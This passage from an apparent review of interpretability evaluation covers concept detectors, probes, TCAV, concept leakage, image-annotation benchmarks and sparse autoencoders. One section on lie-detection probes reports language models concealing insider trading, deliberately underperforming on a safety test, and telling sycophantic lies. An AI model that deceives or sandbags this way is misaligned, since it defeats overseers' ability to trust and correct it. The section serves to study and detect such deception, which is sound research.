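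The groupings came from the network, but repeated merging produces a tree from almost any data. Naming the groups from WordNet and then scoring them against WordNet also makes agreement somewhat more likely. Horta and colleagues therefore included an important control, an untrained network. Ordinary trained networks recovered the hierarchy reasonably well, and networks trained to predict its broader categories did better, though their training had supplied part of the structure.

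Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for a hierarchy in language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represented a category such as "animal" or "mammal" by a vector. Making a text more about animals, they reasoned, shouldn't by itself change whether the animal is more likely to be a mammal or a bird. The step from "animal" to "mammal" should therefore be perpendicular to the vector for "animal":

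animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

They tested this on more than 900 WordNet categories in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, after transforming the space so that its geometry better reflected meaning. The results closely matched the prediction. Vectors estimated from some of a category's words also picked out other words in the same category. This is good evidence that the models represent these categories.

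The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argued that right angles arise almost automatically in spaces with so many dimensions, and found them in cases that should have had no such structure.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Give 100 animal words vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, so that no pair is more alike than any other. Let "animal" be the average of all 100 vectors and "mammal" the average of any 20 of them. The product animal · mammal is 20 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.01, and animal · animal is 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01. Because these are equal, "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", even if the 20 "mammals" are chosen at random. Park and colleagues estimated their vectors in a more elaborate way, but the example shows why a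 WordNet hierarchy needs to be compared with arbitrary groupings of the same words.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder they used to read a network. They gave each general latent its own small dictionary of more specific latents, which can be active only when the general one is. On language models, this improved both the reconstruction of activations and the interpretability of the latents. It also addresses a cause of absorption, since a specific latent can no longer replace the general one above it.

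In this design, the researchers supply the two levels and training determines which concepts fill them. This imposes much less than a list of names from WordNet would, and the better reconstruction suggests that the structure suits the activations. But every specific latent must still belong to one general latent. Tuna would have to go under fish or food, or appear twice, as it does in WordNet.

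## Did a detector that scored well detect the concept it was named after?

Smeulders and colleagues remarked that a program might find sunsets by looking for a large orange disc. They were warning that a system's success depends heavily on whether its tools happen to suit the query. Such a program could score well on "sunset" without being able to tell a sunset from an orange balloon, and the score would not show this.

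A score measures how well a detector's output agrees with people's labels on one set of pictures. If every orange disc in those pictures is a setting sun, a disc detector and a sunset detector get the same score. Distinguishing them requires pictures of orange balloons, or of sunsets with the sun behind a cloud. Video researchers got such pictures by testing their detectors on footage from a different source.

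### From one channel to another

Yang and Hauptmann (2008), in *A Framework for Classifier Adaptation and its Applications in Concept Detection*, trained detectors for 39 concepts on CNN's news and tested them on CNN and five other channels. Mean average precision was 0.319 on CNN and between 0.129 and 0.176 on the others. The drop surprised them because all the footage was news. The detectors scored slightly lower on NBC, another American channel, than on China's CCTV. In a second test, 36 detectors trained on news from all six channels scored 0.316 on news and 0.166 on documentaries.

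Some of the drop may be because relevant shots were rarer on other channels. Average precision tends to fall when relevant shots are rarer, and a concept that is common on CNN may be rare elsewhere. But the scores fell by roughly half on every other channel, which would be a strange coincidence if rarity were the only cause.

Yang and Hauptmann's other paper that year, *(Un)Reliability of video concept detection* (2008), concluded that most detectors built in the usual way were unreliable outside the domain they were trained on. Support vector machines, the standard classifiers for this work, seemed to learn little beyond memorising most of the positive training examples. They performed about as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the most similar ones. Memorised examples can work well for a news channel that uses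 the same studio and graphics every evening, but they don't help much with another channel's studio. Detectors for frequent concepts tended to be more reliable.

Training new detectors for every source was expensive. At one second per shot and concept, Yang and Hauptmann put the labelling for TRECVID's news collections at 191 hours in 2003 and 1,652 hours in 2006. They proposed to correct an old detector with a few labelled examples from the new source:

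new detector(x) = old detector(x) + correction(x)

The program searches for the smallest correction to the old detector that fits the new examples. This worked better than keeping the old detector or training a new one on the same few examples, so the old detectors had learned something useful about their concepts, even if much of what they learned was about CNN.

Snoek and Smeulders, at Amsterdam, thought the criticism went too far. In *Visual-Concept Search Solved?*, they compared their group's 2006 and 2009 search engines on 36 concepts, using 85 hours of international news and 56 hours of Dutch documentaries. Scores roughly doubled in three years, whether the training and test footage came from the same collection or different ones, so better features had improved more than the fit to one source. But scores were still lower across collections, so a detector's score on familiar footage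 overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

The same group then tried to improve detectors for internet video by adding examples from news and documentaries. In *The MediaMill TRECVID 2010 Semantic Video Search Engine*, Snoek, van de Sande and colleagues (2010) report that the extra examples reduced the estimated mean average precision from 0.083 to 0.069. Using the highest score among a shot's frames, rather than the average, brought it back to 0.083. None of the four runs they submitted combined that change with internet examples alone, so it is unclear whether the extra examples still lowered precision.

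### Perfect scores on random labels

A classifier can also get a high score when there is no concept to detect. Suppose someone labels each picture in a set by tossing a coin, then trains a linear classifier to separate the heads from the tails. Whether the classifier can separate them perfectly depends on how many pictures there are and how many numbers describe each one.

The simplest case is four points on a line, where a linear classifier can make only one cut. There are 16 ways to label the points with two classes. One cut can separate the classes if the label changes at most once from left to right, which is true of 8 of the 16.

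Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. If n points in d dimensions are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, so getting at most d heads is as likely as getting more than d, and half of all labellings are separable.

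When activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. With 8,194 examples, it can separate half of all possible labellings. The share falls sharply around that point, from more than 99.999% at 7,800 examples to less than 0.001% at 8,600. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures of a concept, so a classifier's perfect separation of those pictures from a similar number of random ones is no evidence that it has learned the concept.

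The remedy is to test the classifier on examples it didn't see in training. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the training labels give no information about the new ones, so the classifier will get about half of the new ones right. Good accuracy on enough held-out examples rules out this kind of luck.

A high score on held-out pictures doesn't show that a detector detects the concept it was named after, because a cue that goes with the concept in the training pictures usually goes with it in the held-out pictures too. Suppose a "boat" detector actually detects water. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, 100 show boats, and 90 of those show water, as do 45 of the pictures without boats. The detector finds 90 percent of the boats with a precision of 0.67. In a collection of 1,000 seaside photographs with the same number of boats, 540 of the other 900 pictures show water. The detector still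 finds 90 percent of the boats, but its precision falls to 0.14, a drop that testing on more held-out pictures from the first collection would not have revealed.

### Probes and control tasks

Training a probe is much like training a concept detector, and it leaves the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the activation, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. Training adjusts them until p is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the rest. Some researchers instead use a small neural network with one or two hidden layers as the probe, in case the property is present in a less direct form.

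The more powerful the probe, the harder it is to know whether the network represented the property or the probe computed it. As an extreme example, the pixels of a photograph contain all the information needed to recognise a dog, but nobody would conclude from a good dog classifier that pixels represent dogs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

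selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the large network is nearly as accurate on nonsense. Its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably help.

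Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2 percent against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and the word alone is often enough to guess its part of speech. As with water and boats, a probe can do well on "noun" by recognising words that are usually nouns.

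Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, while in real language "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a learned prompt to get answers from the language model itself. It scored 74.5 percent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Measuring selectivity this way assumes that the probe alone learns the random labels, and here the language model may have helped.

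*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to memorise the labels than when it can read the property from the activations with a short rule, even if the final accuracy is the same. Researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity before using this measure.

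Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on irrelevant patterns. Even high selectivity doesn't rule this out, because assigning random labels to words shows how well a probe can memorise words, not whether it relies on water to find boats.

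A control has to target the particular shortcut that a researcher is worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state comes. To test for this, the paper also trains control probes on the real labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Position alone therefore can't explain the real probes' scores. The equivalent test for a boat detector would compare boats on water with water that has no boats.

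### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues called their zebra test TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). As before, a is the activation of a photograph and h is the rest of the network, which turns a into a score for "zebra". If v is the concept vector for "striped", scaled to length 1, the photograph's sensitivity to stripes is

S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(a) · v

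The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the "striped" vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a sensitivity above 0.

A score near 1 means that the concept mostly pushes the answer towards "zebra", and a score near 0 means that it mostly pushes the answer away. Only the sign of each sensitivity matters, so effects of 0.4 and 40 count the same. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that a concept with no effect also scores 0, because a sensitivity of zero isn't positive.

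Kim and colleagues judged whether a concept's scores were consistent across training runs by using a t-test to check whether their average differed from 0.5. The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on four networks for which the right answer was roughly known. Each network was trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and the share of wrong captions differed between networks. Testing the networks on photographs without captions then showed how much each relied on the caption. For cabs, the networks relied on the picture, and for cucumbers, some relied on the caption more than others did. TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. When 50 people judged the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a network's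 answer, they were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

A medical example was also encouraging. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, aneurysms scored fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. The network often mistook mild cases for the next grade up, so the score pointed to a real fault.

But statistical significance is easy to achieve with 500 runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 differs significantly from 0.5, though few people would call such a concept important.

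A more serious problem appears in the last layers, where h is often linear. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so every vector scores exactly 0 or 1 (unless it is perpendicular to the gradient). A vector made from random pictures has an even chance of scoring 1. All the runs for "striped" use the same striped pictures, so their vectors may all have a small positive component along the gradient and score 1 every time. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors. This helps only if researchers look at the spread of the random scores, about half of which are also 1, and not just at the averages.

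*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes averaging over many runs as part of the method's official implementation. Averaging makes the result more stable, but it can't correct an error that every run shares.

### Which way does the vector point?

Even a vector that perfectly separates images with a concept from images without it may point in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where stripes raise the first and brighter photographs raise both equally. A classifier can cancel out brightness by subtracting the second number from the first, so it learns the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photograph moves the activation in the direction (1, 0), because it changes only the first number.

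Now suppose the network's answer depends only on the second number. Stripes then have no effect on the answer, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which a researcher would read as evidence that stripes strongly count against the answer.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found errors of this kind in experiments with two-dimensional data and artificial pictures of birds. The networks were insensitive to the concept, so the score should have been 0.5, but vectors from support vector machines produced arbitrary scores. In the example above, a difference of mean activations would give the right direction, (1, 0), if both groups were equally bright. If the striped pictures were brighter, the vector would again include brightness.

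*Explaining Explainability* identified three further complications. First, a vector from one layer may have no counterpart in another layer that has the same effect when added, so a result about "stripes" applies only to the layer it came from. Second, vectors can be entangled, meaning that the vector for one concept partly represents another. Kim and colleagues had expected this for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, but it also happens when two things merely tend to appear together. Third, a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If most of the striped animals stand on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left.

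### Change the pictures, change the explanation

The choice of example pictures is very important. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-recognition network. Any difference between the explanations therefore had to come from the photographs and their labels.

A simple formula, fitted to predict the network's answers from the concepts labelled in each picture, gave different main concepts for "hockey arena" depending on the dataset. These were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection, which names each unit after the labelled concept it overlaps most, gave very different names to 60 of 123 units when the dataset changed. It named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

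Concept activation vectors did no better. Across 32 concepts, the vectors learned from the two collections for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors were good classifiers on the collections they were learned from. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that differences between the collections caused the low similarity. For instance, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures but 0.5 percent of ADE20k's.

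Differences in what appears alongside a concept are a likely cause of the low similarity, but probably not the only one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same examples, and training may produce one that mainly cancels noise. If two vectors trained on separate halves of ADE20k also had a low similarity, the method of computing the vectors would explain more of the result than the differences between collections. Either way, a researcher can't treat one of these vectors as the network's own direction for "dog".

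Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended choosing pictures similar to those the network was trained on. This makes sense for explaining the network's ordinary behaviour, but the chosen pictures would also share the training data's coincidences, such as boats appearing with water.

They also questioned whether the concepts in an explanation are simple enough to explain anything. A network presumably can't recognise a bathroom by its toilet if toilets are harder for it to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and compared average precision, adjusted for how common each item was. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For the bird photographs used with concept bottleneck models, the figures were 2.3 percent for the attributes and 65.9 percent for the species. In one explanation of "bathroom",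 all five concepts, including toilet, shower and bathtub, were harder to learn than "bathroom".

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. A whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, but only a linear classifier was trained to recognise the concepts, using features from a network trained for something else. Switching to features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but that network hadn't been trained to recognise toilets either. The gap is large enough to cast doubt on many explanations, though it doesn't prove that the network ignores toilets.

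Long explanations also made concepts harder to recognise. In studies with 125 people, participants recognised 72 percent of the concepts in a picture when there were 8 to look for, and 57 percent when there were 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. With explanations of 8 concepts, participants predicted the network's answer correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they saw example pictures instead, but individual results varied so widely that this difference means little.

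In language models too, the concept a unit seems to detect can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, a language model from Google. Within one dataset, the top sentences often had an obvious theme. With sentences from another source, the same unit often seemed to represent a different theme. The same happened with combinations of units, including random combinations.

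They attributed this partly to the narrowness of common datasets. If a unit responds to a complicated mixture of properties, a collection of encyclopedia articles may contain only one kind of sentence that fits, and a collection of novels may contain another. A name based on either collection fairly describes the unit's behaviour there but is wrong in general. People who name the latents of a sparse autoencoder from their top examples run the same risk, which they can reduce by checking the name on text from several sources.

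### What else a concept unit can carry

In a concept bottleneck model, each unit has a name from the start, and its accuracy on the labelled concept is easy to check. But a unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and that number can carry extra information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the unit for "black wings" gives 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the rest of the model can use the difference to tell the two species apart.

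*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that units trained to detect a concept can also carry other information. In one experiment, the only concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. These concepts should not help a model tell whether other digits are odd or even, but a model could do so better than chance using the units' exact values.

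Rounding every value to yes or no removes the extra decimals and often lowers accuracy. Part of a bottleneck model's accuracy may therefore come from information that its concepts aren't supposed to contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures, one for information about the answer that leaks into the concepts and one for information that leaks from one concept into another. The measures predicted well how a model behaves when somebody corrects its concepts. The bird example fits this finding, because changing 0.91 to 1 corrects nothing about the wings but may change the model's answer from crow to blackbird.

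### Probes for truth and deception

Probes that detect whether a language model is telling the truth would be very useful, so a misleading score could do real harm. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that could separate true statements from false ones and found that the probes failed on statements containing "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave a neat explanation in *Truth is Universal*. Models appear to use two directions. Along one of them, which we can call g, true statements always lie on the same side. Along the other, p, the sides switch when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns roughly g + p. For negated statements, truth lies in the direction g − p. If g and p are perpendicular, the product of the two directions is

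(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g and p are also the same length, this is zero, and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves g, which works for both. The first probe had high accuracy and did contain information about truth, but it also included p, which happened to correlate with truth in its training data.

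Results on deception have since been more encouraging. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as a model following instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them in more realistic situations, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. A randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 percent of the time. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses.

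This is much better transfer than the video detectors achieved between CNN and NBC, but it still wouldn't be enough for many uses, as the researchers said. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a 1 percent false alarm rate means only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) got a similar result in *Among Us*, a paper named after a game in which some players must hide that they are impostors. Probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest also worked well on lies that models told while playing the game.

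*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detection methods, including a probe, on a wider range of lies, using 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The methods consistently missed certain kinds of lies, and had particular trouble when the conversation alone wasn't enough to determine whether the model had lied.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these findings. Its probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, such as facts, definitions and logic, but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. The models seem to have a general direction for truth as well as narrower ones, and a probe trained on one kind of example may learn a narrow one.

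Yang and Hauptmann used a similar remedy for video, improving an old detector with only a few labelled shots from the new channel. This will be harder to do for deception. Anyone can see whether a shot from NBC contains a boat, but if a model starts lying convincingly in a new way, researchers may not know which of its answers to label as lies.

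## Did benchmark gains reflect real progress?

Researchers use a benchmark to compare methods on the same pictures and labels. Shortcuts, such as recognising boats by the water, don't necessarily spoil the comparison, because every method can use them. But they may let a crude method score as well as a sophisticated one, and researchers then can't learn much from the scores about what the sophistication achieved. This happened in automatic image annotation, where a program assigns keywords to unlabelled pictures so that people can search for them.

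### Translating regions into words

A program can learn a French–English dictionary from sentences paired with their translations, without being told which words match. *Object Recognition as Machine Translation* (Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to photographs and their keywords. Its program divided each photograph into regions, described each region by 33 numbers for its colour, texture, shape and position, and sorted the regions into 500 types called blobs. It then had to learn t(w | b), the probability of word w given blob b.

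The difficulty is that the keyword "tiger" belongs to a whole photograph, so the program doesn't know which blob is the tiger. It starts with a guess and repeats two steps. First, it divides each keyword among the blobs in the photograph:

share of word w given to blob b = t(w | b) ÷ sum of t(w | b′) over every blob b′ in the photograph

It then adds up these shares over all the photographs and uses the totals to recalculate t.

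Suppose one photograph has the keywords "sky" and "plane" and contains a blue blob and a grey one. Another has "sky" and "grass", with a blue blob and a green one. If the program starts with equal probabilities, after one round the blue blob has a probability of 0.5 for "sky" and 0.25 for each of the other two words. After two rounds, these are 0.6 and 0.2. Grey has begun to favour "plane", because blue already explains "sky". (The full method also estimates how likely each word is to match each region in a photograph, which this example leaves out.)

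Duygulu and colleagues trained the program on 4,500 photographs from Corel's stock collection and tested it on 500 others. Only 80 of the 371 keywords were the most probable word for any blob, so the program could never assign the rest. Fourteen words had recall above 0.4 and precision above 0.15. In a hand check of 100 photographs, the program put some of the best words, such as "ocean", on the right region up to 70 percent of the time. But it confused foals with grass, because photographs of foals almost always included grass.

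### Simple methods catch up

Other researchers adopted the same 5,000 photographs, which made it easy to compare new methods with old ones. Hare and colleagues used them for their colour-histogram system, which was much simpler than the translation model. They put the colour counts and keywords of the training photographs in one table and used linear algebra to summarise it in 43 dimensions. This gave each word and photograph a direction in the same space, so a search for "snow" returned the photographs whose directions were closest to the word's.

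This histogram method used no information about regions, texture or shape, but at equal recall it was more precise than the translation model on nine of the 14 words compared (the paper's text gives the total as 15). For "snow", its precision was 0.54, against 0.17 for the translation model. It did worse on all four animal words and on "petals", where its precision was 0.13 against 1.00. Average precision over all 14 words was nearly the same, at 0.28 for the histogram and 0.29 for the translation model. Without "petals", the averages are 0.29 for the histogram and 0.23 for the translation model.

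The comparison also favoured the translation model, because it used the words that model had handled best. However, the translation model could locate the snow within a photograph, which the histogram method could not do. Searching for whole photographs did not measure this ability, although it was the main advance in the original work.

Yavlinsky, Schofield and Rüger (2005), in *Automated Image Annotation Using Global Features and Robust Nonparametric Density Estimation*, also got good results from colour alone. They grouped each photograph's colours into 16 clusters and measured how much work it would take to turn one photograph's clusters into another's. For each keyword, they estimated how densely its training photographs surrounded a new one. Precision was 0.16 and recall 0.19, the same as for the Continuous Relevance Model, a more elaborate method that modelled the regions of each photograph.

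In 2008, Makadia, Pavlovic and Kumar complained in *A New Baseline for Image Annotation* that researchers rarely compared their methods with anything simple. Their baseline measured the distance between two photographs on each of seven colour and texture features, scaled each distance to lie between 0 and 1, and averaged them. It gave a new photograph the keywords of the most similar training photograph, adding keywords from the next most similar ones if there were fewer than five. MBRM and SML, in the table below, were among the best published methods at the time.

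| Method on the Corel photographs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MBRM (2004) | 24% | 25% |
| SML (2007) | 23% | 29% |
| Nearest neighbours, one colour histogram | 20% | 23% |
| Nearest neighbours, seven features with learned weights | 24% | 29% |
| Nearest neighbours, seven features with equal weights | 27% | 32% |

The baseline also beat MBRM on two larger collections, with precision of 28 percent versus 24 percent on one and 22 percent versus 18 percent on the other, so its success wasn't limited to Corel.

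The baseline wasn't entirely untuned, however. When Makadia and colleagues took keywords equally from all five nearest neighbours, precision fell to 23 percent and recall to 24 percent, about level with MBRM. Their rule for choosing keywords therefore changed the scores by as much as the gap between the baseline and its rivals. This shows how little the methods differed in performance, though it doesn't justify the complicated ones.

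### What made Corel easy

Corel sold its photographs on themed CDs, and the pictures on a CD often came from one or a few locations. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data*, Westerveld and de Vries (2003) searched 39 of these themes by example, counting a result as relevant if it came from the same theme as the query. Mean average precision was 0.36 for English pub signs, 0.31 for Arabian horses and 0.05 for Namibia.

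To find out why searches for horses did so well, the researchers searched separately with the horses and the grass from a photograph. The results showed that the program was matching the green background. They suspected that it also found pub signs by the clear blue sky behind them. The average score over all the themes was 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the same model on video from TREC, the evaluation programme where TRECVID began. The two tests used different queries and rules of relevance, so the fourfold difference can't be attributed to the backgrounds alone.

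Researchers also chose different themes from the hundreds of CDs available. *The truth about Corel* (Müller, Marchand-Maillet and Pun, 2002) found that results were highly sensitive to this choice and to the measure of success, so a researcher could raise a score substantially without improving the method. The fixed set of 5,000 photographs removed this freedom, but the matching backgrounds remained.

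Yavlinsky and colleagues tried to build a more realistic test from 7,560 Getty photographs by many suppliers. For one-word searches, their colour method had a mean average precision of 0.27 on Corel and 0.08 on Getty. Random ranking would have scored 0.03 on Corel and 0.02 on Getty, so colour helped on both collections, but much less on Getty, where the method scored about three and a half times as high as chance, compared with about nine times on Corel.

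### Trying the systems at home

Pavlidis noticed the same difference when looking for software to find pictures of the family dog, and came across only three systems that the public could try online. Given a picture of a dog, Retrievr returned some cats but no dogs. VIMA found some dogs. ALIPR, which suggested keywords, didn't suggest "animal". It matched a black dog in front of a yellow wall with athletes in black and yellow stripes, and with pornography, apparently because the floor was the colour of skin.

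These were a few searches by one critic, Pavlidis, and Retrievr and VIMA were searching a huge collection of Flickr photographs. He didn't rerun any paper's experiments, so the failures don't refute a published result, but they show that good published results were a poor predictor of how well a system worked when someone else supplied the picture.

Pavlidis thought that researchers often encouraged this problem unintentionally. If they found a mistake while testing on a few thousand familiar pictures, they would probably adjust the system before publishing. He also objected to reporting success rates without asking what rate would be useful. Programs for reading printed text had once scored 97 or 98 percent in published papers, which still meant more than 50 errors per page. He adapted an old joke in which the theory that all odd numbers are prime is considered publishable because it is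 right for 83 percent of the odd numbers from 3 to 13, all except 9.

### Independent judges

TRECVID dealt with several of these problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied the test video and set the search topics. Groups submitted ranked lists of shots, and the institute's assessors judged those near the top. Groups could not choose a favourable subset of the test videos or mark their own results, and poor scores counted as much as good ones.

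The assessors couldn't watch every shot for every topic, so shots they hadn't judged counted as irrelevant. This worked well for comparing the groups that had contributed lists. But if a later method found 20 relevant shots that every earlier system had missed, they would all count as mistakes, and this was most likely to happen with a new kind of method.

Realistic tests could also be too hard to be informative. Westerveld and de Vries found that changing their model's settings made statistically significant differences on Corel, but scores on the TREC video were too low to distinguish the settings. They therefore still considered Corel useful for tuning, but warned against generalizing from it to other collections. They left open what kind of test would be both realistic and manageable.

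Independent assessors also could not guarantee that people would search for a topic, or that a detector would work on another channel. Santini (2006) raised a more fundamental objection in *Benchmarking Without Ground Truth*, where he considered it naive in many respects to assume that every picture has one correct category. A shared set of judgements makes scores comparable even if another person would have judged differently.

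### Counting words as a baseline

In 2025, interpretability researchers began testing sparse autoencoders against simple alternatives, much as Makadia and colleagues had done for image annotation methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used two of Google's Gemma 2 language models and 500 concepts from published descriptions of latents. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it and texts that didn't. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

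| Method | Average detection score |
|---|---|
| Difference between mean activations | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 |
| Asking a language model | 0.93 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 |
| Counting the words in the text | 0.91 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.70 |

The row for latents chosen from examples suggests that the descriptions caused much of the sparse autoencoders' terrible result in the last row. Huurnink and colleagues found the same when they chose video concepts from labelled shots instead of by matching descriptions. But choosing from examples gives up one of the autoencoder's advantages, because someone with labelled examples could train a probe instead.

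Word counting plays the role in this benchmark that colour histograms played in image retrieval. It uses no activations but scores within 0.03 of the best method, so most of the test can be solved from vocabulary alone. A score of 0.94 is therefore not strong evidence that a method has found how the network represents a concept, whether the method uses probes or latents.

*AxBench* also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Asking the model to include the concept averaged 0.89, while the sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17. A difference of means, one of the best methods for detecting concepts, scored only 0.24.

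Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that latents which respond to a concept aren't necessarily the ones that make a model produce it. Selecting latents by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made sparse autoencoders competitive with some methods trained on labelled examples. Their low score in the original comparison was therefore partly due to a poor way of choosing latents, but even tripling that score of 0.17 would leave them well behind prompting.

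### Do latents make better probes?

A probe can take latents as input instead of the original activation. The latents are calculated from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. They might still help by putting the information in a form the probe can use more easily, especially when there are too few examples to train an ordinary probe well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. They included conditions where latents might help: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

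Sparse autoencoders beat ordinary methods on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets, a few wins could be luck. The researchers therefore picked whichever method did best on validation data and then evaluated it on new test data, first choosing from ordinary methods only and then with sparse autoencoder probes added. Adding the probes brought no consistent improvement. This is a fairer test than picking the best video detector after seeing the scores, because in this test a useless addition can make the result worse.

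Some apparent advantages also shrank or disappeared when the baseline improved. Probes on latents initially did well when they could combine information from all the words in a text, but the ordinary probes had used only the activation at the last word. Most of the advantage disappeared once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Latents also helped identify mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods could find them as well.

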